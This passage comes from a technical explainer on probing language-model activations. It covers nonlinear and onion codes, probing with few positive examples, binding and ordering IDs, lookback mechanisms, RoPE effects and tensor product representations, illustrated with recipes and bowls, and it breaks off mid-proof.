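The same thing could happen with the two bowls. A model might represent "in the bowl that this sentence is about" instead of "in the blue bowl". For an ingredient that is in one of the bowls, the two labels agree in sentences about the blue bowl and disagree in sentences about the red one. A probe for "in the blue bowl" trained on both kinds of sentence would then score close to chance. Training the probe only on sentences about the blue bowl and testing it on sentences about the red one would reveal the problem. Its accuracy would fall far below chance, which would show that the probe had found something the model represents.

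A researcher has to guess which condition flips the label. In Othello, the labels "mine" and "yours" seem obvious in hindsight, since the model predicts moves for both players and the same rules apply to each. Nanda and colleagues describe the original choice of labels as "projecting our preconceptions". They add that whether a code counts as linear can depend on the label. If a neuron in a physics model held the square of the distance between two objects, it would be a nonlinear code for distance but a linear one for squared distance, which appears in the law of gravity.

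### A code that no weighted sum can read

It would be easy to tell the black-and-white probe whose turn it is as well, since that depends only on whether the number of moves so far is odd or even. The diagram plots the four cases on two axes, with the colour of the disc at each point.

```
White to move?
      1 |   black        white
        |
      0 |   white        black
        +------------------------
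              0            1      Is the disc mine?
```

No straight line separates the two black corners from the two white ones. Suppose a probe computed $w_1 M + w_2 W + b$ and classified a corner as black when the sum was positive. The black corners would require $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$, which add to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. The white corners would require $b < 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + b < 0$, which add to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b < 0$, a contradiction.

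A nonlinear probe needs only one hidden unit, $h = \max(0,\, M + W - 1)$, which is 1 only in the top right corner. The probe can then answer "black" when $M + W - 2h$ is above a half. Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probes learned something like this.

A linear probe can sometimes read a label that is the exclusive-or of two others, because larger models sometimes represent the extra coordinate the probe needs. In informal experiments on LLaMA-2-13B, linear probes almost perfectly read the exclusive-or of two unrelated facts about a statement, such as whether it began with "Alice:" and whether it contained a negation. There is no settled explanation for this, and an attempt to repeat it with other features on another model reached at most 75% accuracy.

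A puzzle from 2026 shows a different kind of nonlinear code. A small network reads a short text and decides, with more than 95% accuracy, which of eight features the text has: a number, a question, a colour, food, sentiment, a country, a person or a body part. Linear probes on one of the network's hidden layers, which has 64 coordinates, detect seven of the features with an AUROC of at least 0.995. The linear probe for countries scores 0.487, no better than guessing, but a small nonlinear probe on the same activations scores 0.987.

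One solver first checked whether "country" was an exclusive-or, or some other simple combination, of two of the other features. It wasn't: the best of 63 combinations matched the country label 51.2% of the time. The length of the activation vector carried some of the information, with an AUROC of 0.79, and a probe that could use squares and products of the main coordinates reached 0.973. Nearly all of that came from a single direction, which turned out to be close to the one for food. Some made-up values along this direction show how it works:

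| Text | Value along the food direction | Value squared |
|---|---|---|
| Food, no country | +3 | 9 |
| Food and a country | +0.3 | 0.09 |
| A country, no food | −0.3 | 0.09 |
| Neither | −3 | 9 |

The sign of the value along the food direction indicates the food, and its distance from zero indicates the country. A linear probe can separate high values from low ones, but not values in the middle from those at both ends. The square of the value detects countries with an AUROC of 0.976.

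This network was built for a puzzle, so it isn't evidence of how often language models use such codes. But the solver found it easy to produce one on purpose. The solver trained a new network to classify the same features while making countries as hard as possible for a linear probe to read. The network got every feature right about 95% of the time. On countries, the linear probe scored 0.52 and a nonlinear probe scored 0.97.

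Ordinary nonlinear probes also fail on some codes. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, an older design that compresses everything it has read into one vector, to repeat up to nine random symbols in order. Each symbol came from a set of 30. The larger networks gave each position its own set of directions. The smallest had no room for 30 × 9 = 270 combinations of symbol and position, and they used what Csordás and colleagues call an onion code. Each symbol keeps the same direction wherever it occurs, and the vector's length along that direction encodes the symbol's position.

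In a simplified version, each item is 0.4 times the size of the one before. The list "sugar, flour, salt" becomes

$$1 \cdot e_{\text{sugar}} + 0.4 \cdot e_{\text{flour}} + 0.16 \cdot e_{\text{salt}},$$

where each $e$ is an ingredient's direction. To read the list, the network finds the largest component, outputs "sugar", subtracts it, and repeats the process with what remains. If the directions are at right angles, a linear probe can still tell whether sugar is in the list at all, because any value above, say, 0.1 will do. It can't tell whether sugar is item 2, because 0.4 lies between the values for item 1 and item 3.

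Csordás and colleagues trained several probes to recover the whole list from the final vector. They designed one of them specifically for this code, and it removes the code's layers one at a time.

| Coordinates in the vector | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Layer-by-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| 128 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

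The smallest network here repeats 97% of lists correctly, so the information must be present, but both standard probes miss almost all of it. Edits that added and subtracted symbols at the right size changed the network's output as intended 87% of the time, compared with 1% for edits that assumed a linear code.

Lack of room was only part of the cause. Networks of the same size that did not receive their own previous output while repeating the list couldn't subtract each item after producing it, and the linear probe scored 0.89 on them. An onion code suits a network that always reads a list from the beginning, but the paper points out that it would be of little use to a model that has to answer questions about any ingredient in any order. Csordás and colleagues expect that transformers could learn such codes, but they did not test any transformers. Their result refutes the strongest version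 of the idea that networks encode everything as directions, but it does not show that the exceptions matter in large language models.

### Ten recipes with saffron

A linear probe can miss an item that the model represents linearly if the training data contain too few examples of it. If 1% of 1,000 recipes contain saffron, the probe has ten recipes with saffron to learn from and 990 without it. Across the 4,096 coordinates of a Llama 3.1 8B activation, those ten recipes will share many accidental features that the probe could learn instead of saffron. For example, most of the ten may be for rice, or for four people.

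A simple calculation shows how much damage this does. Suppose that saffron shifts the activation by 3 units along one direction, and that every coordinate also varies independently from recipe to recipe with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that knew the right direction would separate recipes with and without saffron almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98. The simplest way to estimate that direction is to subtract the average activation without saffron from the average with it. The error in each coordinate of the estimate then has a variance of

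$$\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{990} \approx 0.101,$$

and over all coordinates the error has a length of about $\sqrt{4096 \times 0.101} \approx 20.3$. The true shift has a length of 3. The estimated direction therefore consists mostly of accidents, and on new recipes it separates the two groups by only

$$\frac{3^2}{\sqrt{3^2 + 20.3^2}} \approx 0.44$$

standard deviations instead of 3.

| Recipes with saffron | Recipes without | Length of the error | AUROC on new recipes |
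|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 20.3 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 500 | 4.0 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 99,000 | 2.0 | 0.96 |

The second row has the same number of recipes as the first, so most of the trouble comes from having only ten positive examples. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which can make the task considerably easier than the calculation assumes. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* reaches a more optimistic conclusion. The calculation shows what can happen, but it doesn't predict the result for a particular model.

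The probe's score is also hard to measure. If the researcher sets aside a random fifth of the recipes for testing, about eight recipes with saffron remain for training and about two go into the test set. Roughly one random split in ten leaves none in the test set. With two, the probe can find both, one or neither, so the results of a good probe and a useless one may differ by a single recipe.

A researcher can test whether the probe misses saffron because it had too few examples by keeping only ten of the recipes with sugar, which the probe normally detects, and training it again. If the probe now misses sugar, its failure on saffron isn't evidence that the model doesn't represent saffron. The researcher can also write several hundred recipes in pairs that differ only in the spice, and see whether the probe's score rises as more of them are used in training.

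More data won't help if the signal is weak. If saffron shifted the activation by a tenth of a standard deviation, even a probe with the exact direction would have an AUROC of only 0.53. A different layer or reading position might help.

### When the probe does the work

A nonlinear probe would have avoided the false negatives in Othello and in the puzzle, but with ten positive examples it would probably do worse than a linear probe, because it has more weights to fit. An older objection is that a powerful probe can compute the answer itself. In the Othello example, the probe's single hidden unit combines two facts that the model represents separately, so its success doesn't show that the model ever combined them.

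Li and colleagues partly addressed this problem by testing probes on a network with random weights. Their nonlinear probes were still wrong at least 25.4% of the time, hardly better than linear ones, so the probes could not have worked out the board from the moves by themselves. This control shows that the probe doesn't do all the computation, but it could still do the last step. The nonlinear probe's results correctly showed that the activations determine every colour, but were misleading about the form in which the model represents the colours. Selectivity has a similar limit because it doesn't test whether a probe combines facts.

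A nonlinear probe can hide where a model processes a property. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) compares linear and nonlinear probes on models that forecast measurements, such as electricity use, rather than text. For properties like volatility, the nonlinear probes already reach their highest score on the model's initial vectors, before any layer has processed them. The linear probes start at about 30 to 42%, where chance is 25%, and gain between 2.9 and 34.5 points after the feed-forward part. The nonlinear probes could calculate volatility from the raw numbers, so their scores were not evidence that the model had processed them. The linear probes' gains showed where the model turned the numbers into a form that its output could use.

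The choice between a linear and a nonlinear probe doesn't always matter. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), nonlinear probes were more accurate overall, but accuracy rose and fell over the same layers with both kinds of probe, and the conclusions stayed the same.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) treats it as a sign of nonlinear encoding when a nonlinear decoder is much more accurate than a lens that applies the model's own output matrix directly to the activation. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compares similar decoders on 72 model-task pairs. The lens recovers the answer in 61 of them, a version of the lens that rescales and shifts each coordinate adds one more, and a nonlinear probe adds another five. No decoder succeeds in the remaining five.

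These gaps probably overstate how much is nonlinear. A lens has fixed weights, and rescaling its coordinates can't rotate one direction into another. Both the lens and its rescaled version would therefore miss a fact that lies along a direction other than the one the output matrix reads, but a trained linear probe might still find it. To show that a code is nonlinear, a researcher has to compare a nonlinear probe with a linear probe trained on the same activations and labels, as the solver of the puzzle did.

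A probe can also be only slightly more flexible than a linear one. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) notes that some work on syntax already needs probes based on squares and products of coordinates. Such a probe would have been enough for the country feature, and it is much less able than a large network to solve a task by itself. For an ingredient, it seems best to start with a linear probe, try different tokens and labels, and use a more flexible probe only if those fail. If the more flexible probe succeeds, the next step is to find the formula it has learned and change the activation accordingly, to test whether the model uses the same encoding.

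### Does the architecture favour linear codes?

Nonlinear codes would be little cause for concern if transformers had to use linear ones. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture favors linear codes, because attention copies information between tokens linearly and the model's final scoring of every word is also linear. They prove that any feature the model reads out through these operations must lie in a set of directions that is the same in every context.

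The theorem covers only features that a linear operation can already decode, which is the assumption a sceptic would question. The feed-forward part of each layer is nonlinear and can read codes that a linear operation can't. Copying between tokens doesn't rule out such codes either, because if attention moves the food-and-country direction from one token to another, the country information moves with it, and a later feed-forward part could still extract it. The strongest constraint comes from the last step, where the model can score each word only with a weighted sum.

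Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, replacing the usual output matrix with a nonlinear output. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In other runs with different random starting weights, the model arranged the numbers on a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. A model with a nonlinear output can therefore use a nonlinear code, but it doesn't have to.

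For recipes, this gives some reason to expect a linear code for an ingredient's name at the token where the model is about to write it. It gives much less reason to expect a linear code for facts that the model uses only in intermediate steps, such as which bowl the sugar is in or that the sugar came second in the list. A linear code for such facts may also use different directions for different item positions, so a single probe for all positions could fail even though separate probes could easily read each direction.

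## How models label items by their order in the text

When a model has to complete "The red bowl contains the", the activation at the last token often encodes something like "the second ingredient" before it encodes "sugar". Attention uses this order information to locate the ingredient, and the activation encodes the ingredient's name only some layers later. A probe for "sugar" can therefore fail at a token and layer where a probe for "second" would succeed.

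Most of the experiments on this pair every item with exactly one person, box or cup. The original recipe doesn't fit that pattern because each bowl gets two ingredients, so sugar is the second ingredient but belongs to the first bowl. A simpler version does fit:

> Fill the blue bowl with flour. Fill the red bowl with sugar. The red bowl contains the

### A label added to the content

To complete this recipe, a model has to link the sugar to the red bowl and the flour to the blue one. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models do this by attaching matching labels, called binding IDs, to both members of a pair. If ingredient $a$ and bowl $c$ form pair number $k$, their activations are

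$$\Gamma_{\text{ingredient}}(a,k) = f(a) + b(k), \qquad \Gamma_{\text{bowl}}(c,k) = g(c) + d(k).$$

The vector $f(a)$ depends only on the ingredient, $g(c)$ only on the bowl, and $b(k)$ and $d(k)$ only on the number of the pair. When the question names the red bowl, the model retrieves the ingredient whose label matches the bowl's.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this in LLaMA-30B with texts about two people, such as Alice, who lives in the capital of France, and Bob, who lives in the capital of Thailand. They couldn't measure $b(1)$ or $b(2)$ separately, but the difference between them is enough for an experiment:

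$$\Delta = \Gamma(a,2) - \Gamma(a,1) = b(2) - b(1).$$

They estimated $\Delta$ by averaging over 500 samples, so that the particular countries cancelled out. Adding $\Delta$ to the activation of the first country and subtracting it from that of the second should swap the two labels without changing the countries. The model should then answer that Alice lives in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table shows how often its answers still agreed with the original text.

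| Labels swapped | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Countries and people | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last row is the most convincing because making both edits at once would not have restored the correct answers if the edits had merely damaged the activations. Random vectors of the same length as $\Delta$ left accuracy at 0.97 or higher.

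The label is not simply the token's location in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt changed the model's position signals so that the activations of the two people gradually moved past each other, the model's answers hardly changed. The labels also carry over between tasks. Using three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels in the task about capitals with labels from a task about fruit. Accuracy was 80%, compared with 88% for the task's own labels and 31% for random vectors; chance was 33%. They also found a question-answering task in which the model links items in another way, so binding IDs are common but not universal. In later work with Stuart Russell, they used this structure to build propositional probes, which read out whole facts about which items belong together.

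If the additive form holds for ingredients, $f(\text{sugar})$ is the same wherever sugar appears in the list, and a single linear probe can read it at sugar's own token. If sugar usually appears at the same place in the training recipes, the probe could learn to detect the label for that place, $b(k)$, instead of $f(\text{sugar})$, so the recipes should vary the order.

### A direction for first, second and third

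The swap experiment shows that a label exists but reveals little about how the labels for successive pairs are related. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for this relationship using texts that place seven objects in seven boxes. They collected activations at the letters that name the boxes and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, most visibly at layer 8, the activations for boxes mentioned later lay further along one direction. This direction encodes a box's ordering ID, which is its place in the order of mention.

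They then moved the first box's activation along the direction in equal steps and asked the model what the box contained. In one text, the first box, Box Z, contained coffee, and the six boxes after it each contained a different object.

| Steps | Object in that place | Model's answer for Box Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | coffee | coffee |
| 1 | stone | stone |
| 2 | map | map |
| 3 | coat | map |
| 4 | string | string |
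| 5 | watch | watch |
| 6 | meat | meat |

The model never answers "coat". Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order covers a range of values along the direction, so a step of fixed size can stay within one range or skip over another. The order is encoded more like a continuous scale than a set of separate categories, which makes neighbours easy to confuse. Feng and Steinhardt had seen a similar effect when they moved two labels close together. The model's accuracy on two pairs fell to about 50%, the same as guessing.

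Order of mention and token position usually rise together, so the direction might have encoded a box's token position instead of its place in the order. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues inserted filler words that move a box to a later token without changing its place in the order. Similarly, adding "Preheat the oven" to the start of a recipe would move every ingredient to a later token but leave sugar second. Dai and colleagues also constructed texts where boxes with different places in the order occur at the same token position.

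The same kind of direction appears in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models, and when models process texts about people who sell, push or bring things. It also seems to cover objects introduced later, since Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B uses largely the same directions to pass on the order of objects in the opening description and of objects that a later instruction adds.

### From the pointer to the word

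Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model gets from an ordering ID to a word. They call the process a lookback, because the model copies a piece of information to two tokens and the later token uses its copy to find the earlier one. Applied to the recipe, it has five steps:

1. The red bowl receives the ordering ID "second bowl", and the sugar receives "second ingredient".
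2. Attention copies "second bowl" to the token "sugar". This copy is the *address*. The ID "second ingredient" is at the same token and is the *payload*, the information to be retrieved.
3. When the question mentions the red bowl, attention brings another copy of "second bowl" to the last token. This copy is the *pointer*.
4. The pointer matches the address at "sugar", and attention brings the payload to the last token, which now contains "second ingredient".
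5. "Second ingredient" becomes a pointer in turn. It matches the same ID at "sugar", and attention finally brings back the word itself.

A match means a high attention weight. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight that the last token $n$ gives to an earlier token $j$ is

$$a_{n,j} \propto \exp\big(W_Q x_n \cdot W_K x_j\big),$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices. The pointer and the address need not be identical vectors. They only need to produce a large dot product after these matrices have transformed them.

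Attention retrieves information from the token "sugar" in steps 4 and 5, but in step 4 it retrieves only an ordering ID. High attention to "sugar" therefore doesn't prove that the last token now contains the word. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this indirect method might be useful because nothing indicates, while a model processes a text, which question will follow. Storing information with an address lets the model retrieve it only when a question requires it.

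The main experiment used short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Llama-3-70B-Instruct outputs "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains. In a second story, Carla first fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with water. The answer to the same question is now "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the activation at the last token of the second story into the first, one layer at a time.

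If an activation copied from the second story into the first already contained the word, the model should answer "tea". It did so in all 80 test cases from layer 56 onwards. Between layers 34 and 52 it answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The copied activation must therefore have encoded "the first drink", which is tea in the second story and beer in the first.

A related experiment located the address. Prakash and colleagues took two versions of a story with the same sentences in opposite order, and replaced the activations at "beer" and "coffee" with those of the same words in the other version. Only the order information differed, yet the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer". In an earlier version of the paper, Prakash and colleagues located this information in a subspace of only 14 dimensions. Together, the experiments give a timetable for Llama-3-70B:

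| Layers | Token | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Character and container | Their own ordering IDs |
| 33–38 | Drink | The IDs of its character and container, and its own |
| 34–52 | Last token | The ordering ID of the drink in the answer |
| 52–56 | Last token | The ordering ID gives way to the drink's name |
| After 56 | Last token | The drink's name |

At layer 45, a probe on the last token could probably detect that the answer is the second ingredient but not that it is sugar. This is an inference, because Prakash and colleagues patched activations and did not train such probes. The activation may also contain traces of "sugar" that the model no longer uses for the answer. Tang and colleagues found that probes at the last token could detect whether a text had mentioned an object. I expect a probe to fail if it has to identify sugar as the answer among all the ingredients mentioned.

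Reading the last token from a layer after 56 would avoid the problem, but in those layers the probe detects little more than the word the model is about to write. Reading at "sugar" also avoids it, but the probe can't show which ingredient the question selects.

Prakash and colleagues also studied Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. The layer numbers will differ in models of other depths. A more serious limitation is that each story has only two characters, two containers and two drinks. With two drinks, a label that seems to mean "second" could also mean "last" or "not the first", and ingredient lists usually have more than two items.

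### Why the middle of a list is harder

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested language models on lists of 3 to 20 groups. The nine models came from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families and had 2 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers ran two tasks on all nine models and ten tasks on two of them. The text in one task describes objects in boxes, and in another it describes musicians who play a kind of music on an instrument.

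Their method extends the experiment with Bob and Carla so that each kind of pointer leads to a different answer. It can be translated into two recipes with four bowls:

| Place | First recipe | Second recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue bowl: flour | red bowl: flour |
| 2 | red bowl: sugar | blue bowl: salt |
| 3 | green bowl: salt | green bowl: sugar |
| 4 | white bowl: yeast | white bowl: yeast |
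| Question | What is in the white bowl? | What is in the blue bowl? |

The researcher copies the activation at the last token from the second recipe into the first, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The model's new answer then indicates what the activation pointed to:

- "sugar" if it pointed to the second place (the *positional* mechanism);
- "flour" if it pointed to the contents of the blue bowl (the *lexical* mechanism);
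- "salt" if it pointed directly to the salt (the *reflexive* mechanism);
- "yeast" if the copied activation made no difference.

The reflexive pointer and the answer itself both lead to "salt", so to tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that its answer did not occur in the first. At the usual layer, the model did not give that answer, because the first text contained nothing for the pointer to refer to. One layer later, it did give that answer, which shows that the answer itself had replaced the pointer by then.

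Models need the reflexive mechanism when an ingredient comes before its bowl, as in the original recipe. Attention only carries information forward, so the ingredient's token can't hold the link between the two. Instead, a pointer to the ingredient is carried to the bowl and from there to the question. In "Fill the red bowl with sugar", the token "sugar" can receive the word "red", which the lexical mechanism can later use to find the sugar. As expected, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found mostly the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group, mostly the lexical one when it came last, and both when it was in between.

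With 20 groups, the positional mechanism alone determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. For many of the other answers, the model named an item close to the position that the activation indicated. The mechanism became weaker in the middle as lists grew longer, which explains why studies with two or three groups had found it sufficient.

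To describe the mixture, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave each item $i$ in the list a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

The positional, lexical and reflexive pointers point to positions $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. The positional term is a bell curve centered on $i_P$, whose width $\sigma$ varies with position and is greatest in the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of only one item, at $i_L$ and $i_R$ respectively. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the weights to results from Gemma-2-2B and measured how similar the predicted probabilities were to the model's own, with 1 meaning identical.

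| Prediction | Similarity |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms, blurred position | 0.95 |
| All three mechanisms, exact position | 0.85 |
| Blurred position alone | 0.69–0.84 |
| Same probability for all 20 items | 0.50 |
| Exact position alone | 0.44 |

The score of 0.44 that Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise in contrast to 0.95 is easy to beat. It comes from a prediction that puts all its probability on one item, which scores badly whenever the model spreads its answers over several. Even giving every item equal probability scores better. Position alone scores much better when the prediction treats it as approximate. The other two mechanisms clearly matter, but part of the improvement over the older account comes from this change.

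The 20% figure comes from an experiment that deliberately makes the three pointers lead to different items. In an ordinary recipe they all lead to the same ingredient, so the figure also doesn't mean that models get most middle items wrong. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional pointer agree with one of the others, Gemma-2-2B consistently named the item that both pointers led to.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a group's position in a list from an activation, using lists of 5, 10, 15 and 20 groups. The first and last groups were easy to separate, but those in the middle overlapped, and more so in longer lists. As a result, a decoder looking for the tenth ingredient out of 20 may return the ninth or eleventh. It would help to report accuracy for each position and count how many errors are off by one, since an average could hide the gap between good accuracy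 at the ends and poor accuracy in the middle.

A probe's failure on the tenth ingredient is also weak evidence that the model has lost track of it, because the model may find the ingredient through the name of its bowl. For middle items, a probe for the ingredient might do better than a probe for its position, since a reflexive pointer to salt has to differ from one to sugar. But the pointer may be encoded along different directions from the word, so the researcher would have to train the probe on activations from the layers that contain the pointer.

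Real recipes also have other text between the ingredients. Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences to the box task, up to about 10,000 tokens in total. The three mechanisms remained, but the lexical one weakened and the positional signal became more diffuse. At the greatest length, the positional signal had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group.

### What the position encoding changes

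How well a model represents order depends partly on how it encodes token positions. Many models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each token's query and key vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position. The attention weight between two tokens can therefore depend on how far apart they are. Some newer models use RoPE in only some layers, or apply it differently from layer to layer.

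Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, measured what this does to ordering IDs. They used three small models, each with 665 million parameters and 30 layers, that other researchers had trained with the same settings apart from attention and position encoding:

- *RoPE everywhere:* every layer uses RoPE and can attend to the whole preceding text.
- *Windows with RoPE:* half of the layers can attend only to the nearest 128 tokens, and every layer uses RoPE.
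- *Windows with partial RoPE:* the same half is limited to 128 tokens, and only those layers use RoPE. The others receive no explicit position information.

Each text lists 20 objects in 20 boxes, in the form "the hat is in Box C". Enouen and Galhotra trained two linear probes on the activation at the box's letter at layer 15, the last layer before the models retrieve an answer. The first probe predicts the box's place in the list, where chance is 5%. The second predicts which of 82 objects is in the box, where chance is about 1.2%. Each probe was trained on 20,000 examples from 1,000 texts and tested on another 1,000 texts. The models were trained first on texts of up to 16,000 tokens and then up to 32,000, and the table gives results after both stages.

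| Model | Order, 16K | Object, 16K | Order, 32K | Object, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE everywhere | 94.8% | 99.0% | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| Windows with RoPE | 91.6% | 98.8% | 92.7% | 99.0% |
| Windows with partial RoPE | 82.7% | 99.4% | 83.9% | 99.5% |

Limiting attention to a window lowers the order probe's score by about three points or less. Removing RoPE from the other layers as well lowers it by about nine more, while the object probe stays at around 99%. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the layers with position information attend to too little of the list, and the layers that attend to all of it have no direct information about position. They predict that a smaller window would make the order still harder to read, but they have not tested this.

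The object probe beats the order probe in all three models. This is compatible with the timetable from Llama-3-70B because the reading positions differ. The probes here read at the box's letter, which comes directly after its object in the same clause, so attention has already brought the object's identity there. At the end of a question, the model still has to find the right clause, and the order can be available before the object.

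The probe's 94.8% accuracy is also surprisingly high given how much the middle places overlapped in Gemma-2-2B. Even if all the errors fell on the ten middle places, the probe would be right about 90% of the time there. The models and training data differ, so the two results don't strictly conflict. The model with RoPE everywhere also makes fairly little use of the order that the probe detects. When Enouen and Galhotra repeated the patching experiment on it, its answer followed the positional pointer in only 17.6% of cases and the lexical one in 56.6%. With partial RoPE, the figures were 10.0% and 68.6%.

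A similar shift appears in 22 publicly available models, measured by the ratio of answers that followed the positional pointer to answers that followed the other two. The ratio was at least 0.59 in all 13 models that use RoPE uniformly and at most 0.53 in all nine that vary the encoding between layers. However, the gap between the groups is small, the uniform models don't have the higher ratio on every task, and seven of the nine mixed models belong to the Gemma-3 and Gemma-4 families. The three small models are better evidence that the encoding itself causes the shift, because they differ in little else.

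The shift also affects which questions a model gets right. Enouen and Galhotra hid four numbers in a long text, each labelled with a four-word key, and asked for the number that matched one key. When the keys had no words in common, the small model with RoPE everywhere was right 97.0% of the time and the one with partial RoPE 88.2%. When the keys shared two words, the scores fell to 84.6% and 57.4%. But the model with partial RoPE did much better when asked for several numbers at once, scoring 80.8% against 35.0% on one such task. If the same pattern holds for recipes, a model with partial RoPE would be more likely to mix up the small blue bowl and the large blue bowl, even though a probe at either bowl could read its contents almost perfectly.

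## Decoding an item from its position: the algebra and a worked example

Take the activation at the full stop of "Put the sugar and the salt in the bowl." If it holds both ingredients and their order, it can't simply be the sum of a vector for sugar and a vector for salt, because "the salt and the sugar" would give the same sum. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, make this point with "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". The additive labels that Feng and Steinhardt found don't solve the problem either. They work at an ingredient's own token, where there is only one ingredient to label. When one activation adds up two labelled ingredients,

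$$f(\text{sugar}) + b(1) + f(\text{salt}) + b(2) = f(\text{salt}) + b(1) + f(\text{sugar}) + b(2),$$

so the labels no longer show which ingredient came first.

### Binding and unbinding

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed multiplying each item by its place instead of adding the two. He calls the item a *filler* and the place a *role*. If the ingredient in place $i$ has the vector $f_i$ and the place itself has the vector $r_i$, the whole list becomes

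$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\, r_i^{\top}.$$

Each product $f_i r_i^{\top}$ is a grid with one row for each coordinate of $f_i$ and one column for each coordinate of $r_i$, and each entry is the product of its row's and column's coordinates. Mathematicians call this grid a tensor product, so $H$ is a tensor product representation. Writing the grid's entries in one long row turns it into an ordinary activation vector.

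The reverse operation, *unbinding*, recovers the ingredient in one place. It needs a vector $u_j$ whose dot product with $r_j$ is 1 and whose dot product with every other role vector is 0. Then

$$H u_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\,(r_i \cdot u_j) = f_j.$$

Such vectors exist for all the places exactly when the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Ten places therefore need role vectors with at least ten coordinates.

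The role vectors don't have to be at right angles. With $r_1 = (1, 0)$ and $r_2 = (1, 1)$, the unbinding vectors are $u_1 = (1, -1)$ and $u_2 = (0, 1)$. Reading the first place with $r_1$ instead of $u_1$ would give $f_1 + f_2$, an equal mixture of both ingredients. Smolensky calls this intrusion. The weight of a wrong filler $f_j$ relative to the right one $f_i$ is $r_j \cdot r_i / \lVert r_i \rVert^2$, which is zero only when the two roles are at right angles.

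### Two made-up codes

The next two cases use vectors invented for illustration, not measured in a language model. Both use four ingredients, in the order flour, sugar, salt, yeast. Each ingredient's vector has a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 elsewhere (a *one-hot* vector), so sugar is $(0, 1, 0, 0)$. Each recipe lists two different ingredients.

**Case one: roles at right angles.** Let $r_1 = (1, 0)$ and $r_2 = (0, 1)$. The grid then has one column for each place, and the recipe "sugar, salt" gives

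| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Flour | 0 | 0 |
| Sugar | 1 | 0 |
| Salt | 0 | 1 |
| Yeast | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a sugar probe only on recipes where sugar, if there is any, comes first. The entry for second-place sugar is 0 in every training recipe, so its weight has no effect on the probe's training predictions, and the usual penalty on large weights keeps that weight at zero. The simplest such probe uses only the entry for first-place sugar. The scores below compare it with a probe trained on sugar in both places.

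| Recipe | Trained on first place only | Trained on both places |
|---|---|---|
| sugar, salt | 1 | 1 |
| salt, sugar | 0 | 1 |
| flour, salt | 0 | 0 |

The first probe gives "salt, sugar" the same score as a recipe with no sugar only because of the recipes it was trained on, but a researcher might conclude that the model no longer represents the sugar. Whenever the roles are linearly independent, adding up all the unbinding vectors gives a vector $u$ with $r_i \cdot u = 1$ for every place. Then $Hu = f_1 + \dots + f_n$, which represents the ingredients without their order. If the ingredient vectors are also linearly independent, a linear probe can read from this sum whether sugar is present.

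**Case two: roles that cancel.** Now let each role be a single number, with $r_1 = 1$ and $r_2 = -1$. The activation is the first ingredient minus the second:

$$h = f_1 - f_2.$$

"Sugar, salt" gives $(0, 1, -1, 0)$ and "salt, sugar" gives $(0, -1, 1, 0)$. Reversing the order flips the sign of $h$, so a linear probe cannot detect sugar in both positions.

To prove it, suppose that a probe with weights $w$ and bias $b$ answers "present" when $w \cdot h + b > 0$ and is always right. Let $h$ be the activation for "sugar, salt". Both orders contain sugar, so

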